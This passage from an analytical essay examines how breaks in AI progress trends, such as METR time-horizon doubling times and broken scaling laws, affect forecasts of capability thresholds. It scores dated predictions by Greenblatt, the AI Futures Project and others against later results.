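The forecast was too slow because the relation between compute and the horizon changed. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that both had grown steadily from 2019 to 2025, so their model has no break in 2024. If the old relation had held, compute would have had to grow about tenfold a year to produce METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's compute grew at a fairly steady rate of a little over threefold a year through 2025, nearly the same rate as the old horizon trend. Most of the extra growth must have come from using compute in new ways, such as reinforcement learning,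 so a forecaster who knew OpenAI's future spending exactly would still have missed the break.

The model also leaves out AI that does research. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately assumed that compute, not labour, limits progress in algorithms. They say their forecasts stop applying if AI labour sets off rapid progress without more compute. Under their appendix's figures for the role of researchers, the horizon would eventually grow nearly 50% faster if AI quadrupled researchers' output every year.

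Knowing about inputs can still help predict the direction of a change in capability. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he expected developers to scale up training compute substantially that year, probably mostly for pretraining, and to get large returns. Seven months later, OpenAI's loss figures bore out the part about pretraining. But the ECI had no matching break, so even a correct forecast about an input may not give the size of a change in capability. Epoch AI and Ord were right about the limit on compute growth in reinforcement learning, but the slowdown they thought might follow has yet to appear.

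### Why earlier data can hide a bend

Sometimes the data from before a bend contain almost no trace of it. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, studied how performance changes as developers increase model size, training data or compute. They proposed a formula for curves that bend. With one bend, it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

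Here $y$ is the model's error, $x$ is the scale and $a$ is the error that scaling cannot remove. On a log-log plot, the rest of the error falls with slope $c_0$ well before the bend at $d$, and with slope $c_0 + c_1$ well after it. A small $f$ makes the bend sharp.

Suppose $c_1$ is 1 and the bend is sharp, with $f = 0.1$. At half the scale of the bend, the last factor lowers the removable error by 0.01%, which no realistic experiment could detect. It lowers the error by 7% at the bend and by half at twice that scale. A gradual bend gives more warning. If $f$ is 1, the same factor already lowers the error by a third at half the scale of the bend, though a forecaster could still mistake the early part of the curve for a slightly steeper straight line.

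Caballero and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a small model to add four-digit numbers. They varied the amount of training data and averaged more than 1,000 runs for each amount. The model's error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. To predict the rest of the curve accurately, they needed results that extended to at least 720 examples. They then simulated the same curve with no noise, as if they had unlimited runs, and still needed results up to 415 examples, almost exactly at the bend. They conclude that nobody currently has a way to extrapolate past a sharp bend that lies well beyond the available data.

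The formula does extrapolate well in other cases. It predicted better than four simpler formulas on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks in a standard collection. But most of those fits used data that already included a bend, so the formula is good for projecting a curve after a bend has started and less useful for anticipating one. Such bends are common. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes many curves that start out flat and only later begin to improve steadily, a shape that simple power laws cannot express.

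A chart of AI progress over time is even harder to extrapolate. In the addition experiment, only the amount of data changed, so anyone could have found the bend by training on more examples. In 2024, developers changed the method by using reinforcement learning on reasoning at scale. Earlier models had not been trained this way, so no one could tell from their scores how well it would work.

Developers can anticipate breaks better than outsiders can, because they can try a new method on small models before using it on a large one. Anthropic showed forecasts of a future model's results to METR during the autumn assessment, according to METR's account as quoted by Mowshowitz. Companies may therefore be able to predict some breaks months before outsiders have any data on them.

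### The record of dated predictions

The table compares six predictions about the pace of progress with what happened. The LessWrong analysis is the early-2026 post that predicted the boost from reinforcement learning would fade.

| Date | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Greenblatt: an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 is plausible | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt: the horizon will double about every 170 days for two years | About every 110 days so far |
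| December 2025 | AI Futures Project: AI will speed up research less than the group had thought | Anthropic's progress about 1.9 times as fast |
| February 2026 | LessWrong analysis: growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027 | No slowdown in 2026 |
| 2026 | Greenblatt: a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year | About 1.9 times at Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Greenblatt: progress in 2026 will be faster than in 2025 | Faster on the ECI, about the same on the time horizon |

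Greenblatt appears so often because few people publish predictions precise enough to score. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw good arguments for very fast progress that year and gave an 8-hour horizon by August as an example. GPT-5's horizon was almost two doublings short of that. Horizons had doubled faster in 2025 than before, about every 135 days, but Greenblatt thought this could be a one-time bump from OpenAI's o3, with growth since then close to its historical average.

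Greenblatt therefore forecast slower growth next, with the horizon doubling about every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5, that gives a horizon of 13 to 20 hours by October 2026, depending on whether METR's old or new tasks are used. The best models had reached about 40 hours, so the forecast was one to one and a half doublings too low. Greenblatt had first allowed for too much acceleration and then, after a disappointing model, expected too little.

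The AI Futures Project changed course in a similar way. Its scenario *AI 2027* had AI speeding up AI research, and Mowshowitz puts the pace that METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of that timeline. But in December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, in large part because the group now expected smaller research speed-ups before that point. METR dates the faster slope at Anthropic to October, two months before the new model was published. By the following spring, the group had partly reversed itself. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

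These reversals happen partly because a break takes a long time to show. One weak release can make progress seem to be slowing when it is speeding up, so forecasters who update on each new model will sometimes move in the wrong direction even if they reason well.

The LessWrong analysis predicted that the doubling time would start lengthening in 2026 and return to seven months in 2027. It also said that progress might speed up instead. The 2026 prediction was wrong according to METR's figures, and the 2027 prediction can't be checked yet.

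Greenblatt had also expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, because some of the easy gains from reinforcement learning were gone. By April, several models had beaten that expectation, and Greenblatt thought 2026 would be considerably faster. The ECI supports the revised view. The record ECI score rose by about 10 points from December 2024 to November 2025 and by about 21 over the next year, though Epoch AI changed its method during the second period. But a third of that second period had passed by April 2026, so the revised forecast partly described a change already under way.

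Greenblatt's forecast of a 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up is harder to score because it covered only AI's effect on research, and the 1.9 times figure includes other causes. METR's tentative estimate of AI's share implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The smaller share that follows from Tadepalli's argument implies about 1.4 times, which is still above Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt's forecast would be right, or even too high, only if AI contributed little, as nostalgebraist suspects.

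Greenblatt was probably wrong about how much AI was helping researchers. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, written in April, Greenblatt put the speed-up at 1.6 times for engineering and only 1.15 or 1.2 times for overall progress. Greenblatt's estimate of the speed-up if staff were four times as productive was 1.75 times, which is close to METR's result. A forecaster with a good model of how inputs affect progress can still miss a break because nobody has measured the inputs well.

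Better data on inputs did give some warning. In July, Kwa (2026) examined Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed. At the elasticities that Anthropic and Greenblatt seem to have had in mind, doubled output makes overall progress about 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's lower limit therefore correctly implied faster progress four months before METR's assessment, but it did not imply a pace of 1.9.

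All of these predictions date from 2025 or later, after the 2024 acceleration had begun, so they cannot show whether anyone anticipated that break. For example, Kwa and colleagues correctly predicted in March 2025 that training models to act as agents would probably raise the growth rate, but they had already seen the first signs of the increase in their own data.

In hindsight, it is also easy to find someone who was right. If ten people each guess at random whether progress will speed up, slow down or stay the same, about three will be right once and about one will be right twice in a row. Mowshowitz said after the result that METR's findings on Anthropic did not surprise him, and argues that people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was fast. But by his account, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Cotra thinks the findings point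 to faster progress than most outside researchers had projected.

### Predicting a break from a level of ability

Some forecasters tied a future speed-up to AI capability rather than to a date. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once the best models had horizons of tens of hours, and that a one-month horizon would then arrive sooner. In August 2025, Greenblatt thought automation might start to speed up research substantially once models could do one-month tasks with 80% success, which looked about four years away. The LessWrong analysis forecast that companies would roughly double the pace of their internal research when the 50% horizon reached about six months, in early 2028.

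When METR completed its assessment of Anthropic in late October 2026, the best public models had 50% horizons of about a week. That fits Kwa and colleagues' threshold much better than the other two. Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer horizons, but probably not as long as six months. But if reinforcement learning caused most of the speed-up, the match would be a coincidence.

Even a forecaster who knows the correct threshold can date a break only by also knowing how fast models are approaching it. Models had a one-hour horizon in February 2025. At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues had measured, they would have reached 20 to 40 hours between August 2027 and March 2028. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, they would have reached it between June and October 2026. Someone who foresaw the second break but missed the first would have dated the second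 more than a year too late.

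## How a change of slope moves the forecast date of a threshold

After choosing a doubling time, a forecaster can use simple arithmetic to project from the latest measurement when a threshold will be reached. The same arithmetic shows which mistakes shift that date by months and which by years.

### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose the best models have a horizon of $h_0$ at time $t_0$, and the horizon doubles every $d$ months. They reach a threshold $H^*$ at

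$$t^* = t_0 + dN \qquad N = \log_2(H^*/h_0)$$

where $N$ is the number of doublings left.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the best model's time horizon in February 2025 at around 50 minutes. A working month is 167 hours, about 200 times as long, so reaching it takes $N = 7.65$ doublings. METR's later figure of 59 minutes for the same model would lower $N$ by a quarter of a doubling. The table gives the dates for this threshold, a shorter one and a longer one.

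| Threshold | Doublings left | 7-month doublings | 4-month doublings | 3-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 5.6 | May 2028 | January 2027 | July 2026 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 7.65 | August 2029 | September 2027 | January 2027 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 11.2 | September 2031 | November 2028 | December 2027 |

An error of one month in $d$ moves the date by $N$ months, so the dates of distant thresholds move most. The dates in the fastest and slowest columns differ by 22 months for a working week and by 45 months for a working year.

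A slowdown also delays the threshold date by more than a speedup by the same factor brings it forward. Halving the doubling time $d$ makes the date $dN/2$ earlier, while doubling it makes the date $dN$ later. Starting from seven-month doublings, the one-month horizon would come 27 months sooner if $d$ halved and 54 months later if it doubled. A forecaster who thinks the pace is as likely to halve as to double should therefore have a much longer tail of late dates than of early ones.

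Published forecasts have a long tail of late dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave dates for the full automation of coding, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030. His 10% date was June 2027, about two and a half years earlier, and his 90% date was October 2070, more than 40 years later. Doubts about the slope are only one reason for such a long tail.

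As models get closer to a threshold, the choice of slope changes the forecast date less. A horizon of 40 hours in early October 2026 is two doublings short of a working month. It would get there in May 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months and in December 2027 if it doubled every seven, a difference of seven months. In February 2025, the same two slopes gave dates 26 months apart.

In more elaborate models, the doubling time determines only part of the wait. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, written soon after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, tried different doubling times in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The model forecast that an AI able to automate all AI research would arrive in January 2027 with one-month doublings and in July 2027 with two-month doublings. Because the model starts at the end of 2025, doubling the doubling time lengthened the wait by only about half.

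### Breaks on the way to the threshold

If the doubling time changes from $d_1$ to $d_2$ at a breakpoint $\tau$, the forecaster first subtracts the doublings completed by then:

$$t^* = \tau + d_2\left(N - \frac{\tau - t_0}{d_1}\right)$$

Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months from February 2025 to February 2026, and every four months after that. The first year accounts for 1.7 of the 7.65 doublings needed to reach a one-month horizon, and the remaining 5.9 take about 24 months. The horizon reaches one month in February 2028, a year and a half sooner than without the break.

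Each month of delay in the break postpones the threshold by only $1 - d_2/d_1$ months, which is 0.43 here, so misdating the break by a year shifts the forecast by about five months. An error in the new slope can have a similar effect. Doublings every three months instead of four would bring the threshold six months earlier.

The formula also works for a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* considers a future in which the horizon doubles every 3.5 months for two years and then goes back to doubling every seven. The two fast years contain 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4, which makes horizons about ten times as long as they would have been. The extra doublings would have taken another two years at the old pace, so every later threshold comes two years sooner.

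On a path of continuous acceleration, each doubling takes a fixed fraction $r$ of the time of the one before:

$$t^* = t_0 + d\,\frac{1 - r^N}{1 - r}$$

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the 7.65 doublings take about 22 months instead of 31. The difference is larger for more distant thresholds. Reaching a horizon of one working year takes 28 months instead of 45, and no threshold takes more than 40 months, however distant it is.

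Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead name this as one of two major weaknesses of forecasting from horizons, because people disagree strongly about how fast the trend curves upward. The other is that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. So $N$ is uncertain as well as $d$.

### What the usual interval leaves out

Analysts normally put an interval around a forecast by estimating how much the fitted line could vary. For each source of noise, such as the choice of tasks or errors in the human timings, Kwa and colleagues applied 10,000 random changes to their data and recalculated the date of the one-month horizon. The combined results gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. In every recalculation, growth continues at a single rate up to the threshold.

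More data make such an interval narrower without making a future break any less likely. With independent errors of typical size $\sigma$, the standard error of a fitted slope is

$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t}\,)^2}}$$

where $t_i$ are the models' release dates and $\bar{t}$ is their average. Each new model adds to the sum and shrinks the error. Nothing in the formula represents the chance that the slope will change next year.

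A forecaster can include break risk by simulating many possible futures. For each one, a computer draws a starting slope from the fit, a random waiting time until the next break and a random slope ratio, then calculates when the horizon crosses the threshold. If another break comes before the crossing, it draws again. After several thousand repetitions, the crossing dates form the forecast.

A simple version can be calculated by hand. It uses the February 2025 case and assumes that the seven-month doubling time is known exactly and that at most one break occurs before the threshold. The break either doubles or halves the slope. The chance of a break is constant over time and averages one every seven years, which is roughly the rate in the horizon series so far. The table shows the resulting dates for a one-month horizon, with two variations.

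| Assumption about breaks | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | August 2029 | August 2029 | August 2029 |
| One per 7 years, up or down equally likely | February 2028 | August 2029 | July 2032 |
| One per 7 years, up three times in four | November 2027 | August 2029 | June 2030 |
| One per 3.5 years, up or down equally likely | October 2027 | August 2029 | April 2033 |

If the trend breaks once every seven years and is equally likely to speed up or slow down, the 80% interval is more than four years wide. Break risk alone produces this width, which is about twice that of Kwa and colleagues' interval.

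In this simple version, the median doesn't change, because so many futures have no break and cross the threshold on the same date, but the average does. When upward and downward breaks are equally likely, the average is three and a half months later than August 2029, because slowdowns delay the crossing more than speed-ups bring it forward. When three breaks in four are upward, the average is about two months earlier than August 2029. In a full simulation, where the starting slope also varies, upward breaks would make the median earlier too.

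These intervals are still too narrow on the early side, because the pace had already changed by February 2025. A break takes many months to show in the data, so a forecaster also has to allow for one that has already happened unnoticed. Adding a 15% chance that the slope had already doubled brings the 10% date forward to May 2027. Extrapolating from METR's latest horizon and doubling time also gives May 2027.

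The simulation is only as reliable as the assumed frequency and size of breaks, and the short record of AI progress provides little evidence about either. Its advantage is that these assumptions are visible, whereas leaving breaks out of an interval means tacitly assuming that their frequency is zero.

### Choosing which data to fit

A forecaster who suspects a past break has to decide how much old data to keep. The table uses three doubling times that METR published in January 2026. Each forecast starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025.

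| Models in the fit | Doubling time | 40-hour horizon | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| From 2023 | 131 days | December 2026 | September 2027 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | August 2026 | February 2027 |

The best models reached about 40 hours in early October 2026. The fit from 2024 implied a date two months earlier, the fit from 2023 a date two months later, and the fit to all the data a date eight months later. A forecaster who used the all-data fit and also took the starting level from it, instead of from the latest model, would have predicted an even later date, because recent models lie above that line.

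The case for using all the data is that short windows give noisy slopes. If releases are evenly spaced, a window one third as long contains a third as many models spread over a third of the time, which makes the standard error of the slope about five times as large. A short window may also start at an unrepresentative moment, as the fit from 2024 does.

The shortest windows contain only one or two releases. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated what would follow if Mythos Preview's jump in Anthropic's scores were the start of a new trend. Two months of progress at that rate implied a horizon of 87 hours, and monthly doublings would have taken it past 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. The article described these numbers as extremely uncertain and the jump as probably an outlier. The upper end of METR's later interval for an early version of the model was 55 hours.

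Recent data can be better for forecasting because older data may describe a process that has ended. Models from before 2024 gained little from reinforcement learning on reasoning, so their growth rate is a poor guide to what that training can do. Extra data reduce noise but cannot remove this bias. A shorter window is better when the change in slope is large compared with the error that shortening the window adds, as was the case by January 2026.

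A third option is to average over several models of the trend, weighting each by how probable it seems. After Epoch AI's test of the ECI, for example, someone who started with no preference would give the bent line a weight of 85% and the straight one 15%. The chance of crossing the threshold by a given date is then the weighted average of the chances under each model.

Averaging these probabilities is safer than averaging the doubling times. The plain average of 196 and 89 days is 142 days, but averaging the two slopes gives a doubling time of 122 days. This choice alone moves the forecast date of a one-month horizon by more than three months. A single average also hides the disagreement between the two fits. Weighting February 2027 and July 2028 equally gives an average date in the autumn of 2027, which neither fit predicts.

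Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each used their own weights to average over three ways of estimating what it would take to automate coding. These were based on the time horizon, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

They preferred uplift, and a simple version of that forecast uses the same arithmetic as the time horizon. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part of an engineer's speed that comes from AI, grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the threshold. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the threshold in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which they derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff after allowing for Mythos Preview's jump, would move it to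 November 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the methods differ only in how they set the level of ability needed to automate coding. They share the rest of the forecasting model, so their agreement is little evidence that the shared part is right, including how it treats the chance of a break.

### How published dates have moved

A revised forecast can reflect a new slope, a new threshold or a new view of where models stand. If only the slope changes, multiplying it by $k$ divides the remaining wait by $k$. This also holds for the accelerating path, where the wait is proportional to the first doubling time. Comparing the actual revision with the change expected from the slope alone gives a rough idea of how much the slope contributed.

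The simplest case is METR's forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon. In March 2025, its central date was late 2029. METR's latest horizon and doubling time give May 2027 for the same threshold, and growth since the original forecast accounts for nearly all of the change.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast later in December 2025 mainly because it expected smaller research speed-ups, not because of the measured slope. Horizons had been growing faster than the old trend all year. Kokotajlo wrote on X that events seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" (quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*).

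A steeper slope explains most of the change in Kokotajlo's April 2026 forecast for automated coding. The AI Futures Project had used a median doubling time of 5.5 months, and Kokotajlo shortened it to 4. METR's new task suite showed a faster trend, and newly tested models had stayed on it. Before the revision, Kokotajlo's median date was about 43 months away. The shorter doubling time alone would reduce that to 31 months (43 divided by 5.5/4). The published revision reduced it to about 26, so the change in slope explains about 12 of the 17 months, or roughly 70%.

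Most of the rest probably came from a lower threshold. Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one year. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace, which is slightly more than the remaining gap.

Lifland changed the doubling time less, from 5.5 to 4.5 months, but the median moved at least as far, from early 2032 to mid-2030. By the same calculation, the change in slope accounts for about 13 of those 20 months. A given change in doubling time had more effect because Lifland's date was further away.

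The group updated its forecasts in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", defined roughly as an AI so capable that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. This milestone is more demanding than automated coding, so the dates cannot be compared directly with those from April.

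One calculation separated the effect of the faster slope from that of further automation by extending recent growth in models' research taste (skill at choosing which experiments are worth running) in a straight line. Even with no further speed-up from AI, it put the threshold in July or September 2027, depending on how it treated uncertainty. Other simple extrapolations, based on measures such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

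The change in slope therefore explains most of the revision, but probably not all of it. Kokotajlo's earlier median was about 26 months away. Dividing that by METR's ratio of 1.9 gives 14 months, or early 2028, which is several months later than the date from the straight-line calculation. This suggests the group had also changed its view of how close current models were to the threshold.

To include further automation, the group ran its full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's findings. In futures where AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, the median date was February 2027. The difference from the straight-line result came partly from automation and partly from a higher estimate of models' present research taste. When the group also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth between the two points was then slower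 than in most of the futures originally kept.

A weakness of this filtering is that the resulting date depends on a small and unusual set of simulated futures. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The date also depends on METR's tentative estimate of how much of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why their model had been so far off.

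Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. Mowshowitz thought some people were overreacting and asked whether their forecasts should be so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's capability chart. The arithmetic supports that worry for distant thresholds, where a slightly different slope changes the date by years. For a threshold a year or so away, the forecaster's view of how much ability is still missing matters as much as the slope.

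*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that the forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward that month, from 2031 to about 2028. If Sentinel had assumed the old pace, with its earlier date about 55 months away, METR's ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic would explain roughly 26 of the 36 months in the revision. The ratio of 1.4 for all developers would explain only 16.

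In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) went from expecting superintelligence in "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting it by 2030. His evidence includes METR's report, but his argument depends mainly on how AI affects AI research. After watching AI advance in fields where answers can be checked, he concluded that automating AI research would compress a lot of progress into a single year.

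According to Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is still 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

Disagreement about the doubling time cannot explain a date as late as 2040. Even if the horizon went back to doubling every seven months, it would grow from 40 hours to around 200,000 working years by then. Erdil must therefore expect growth to slow far below its original rate, or think full automation requires abilities that a longer horizon on software tasks does not provide.
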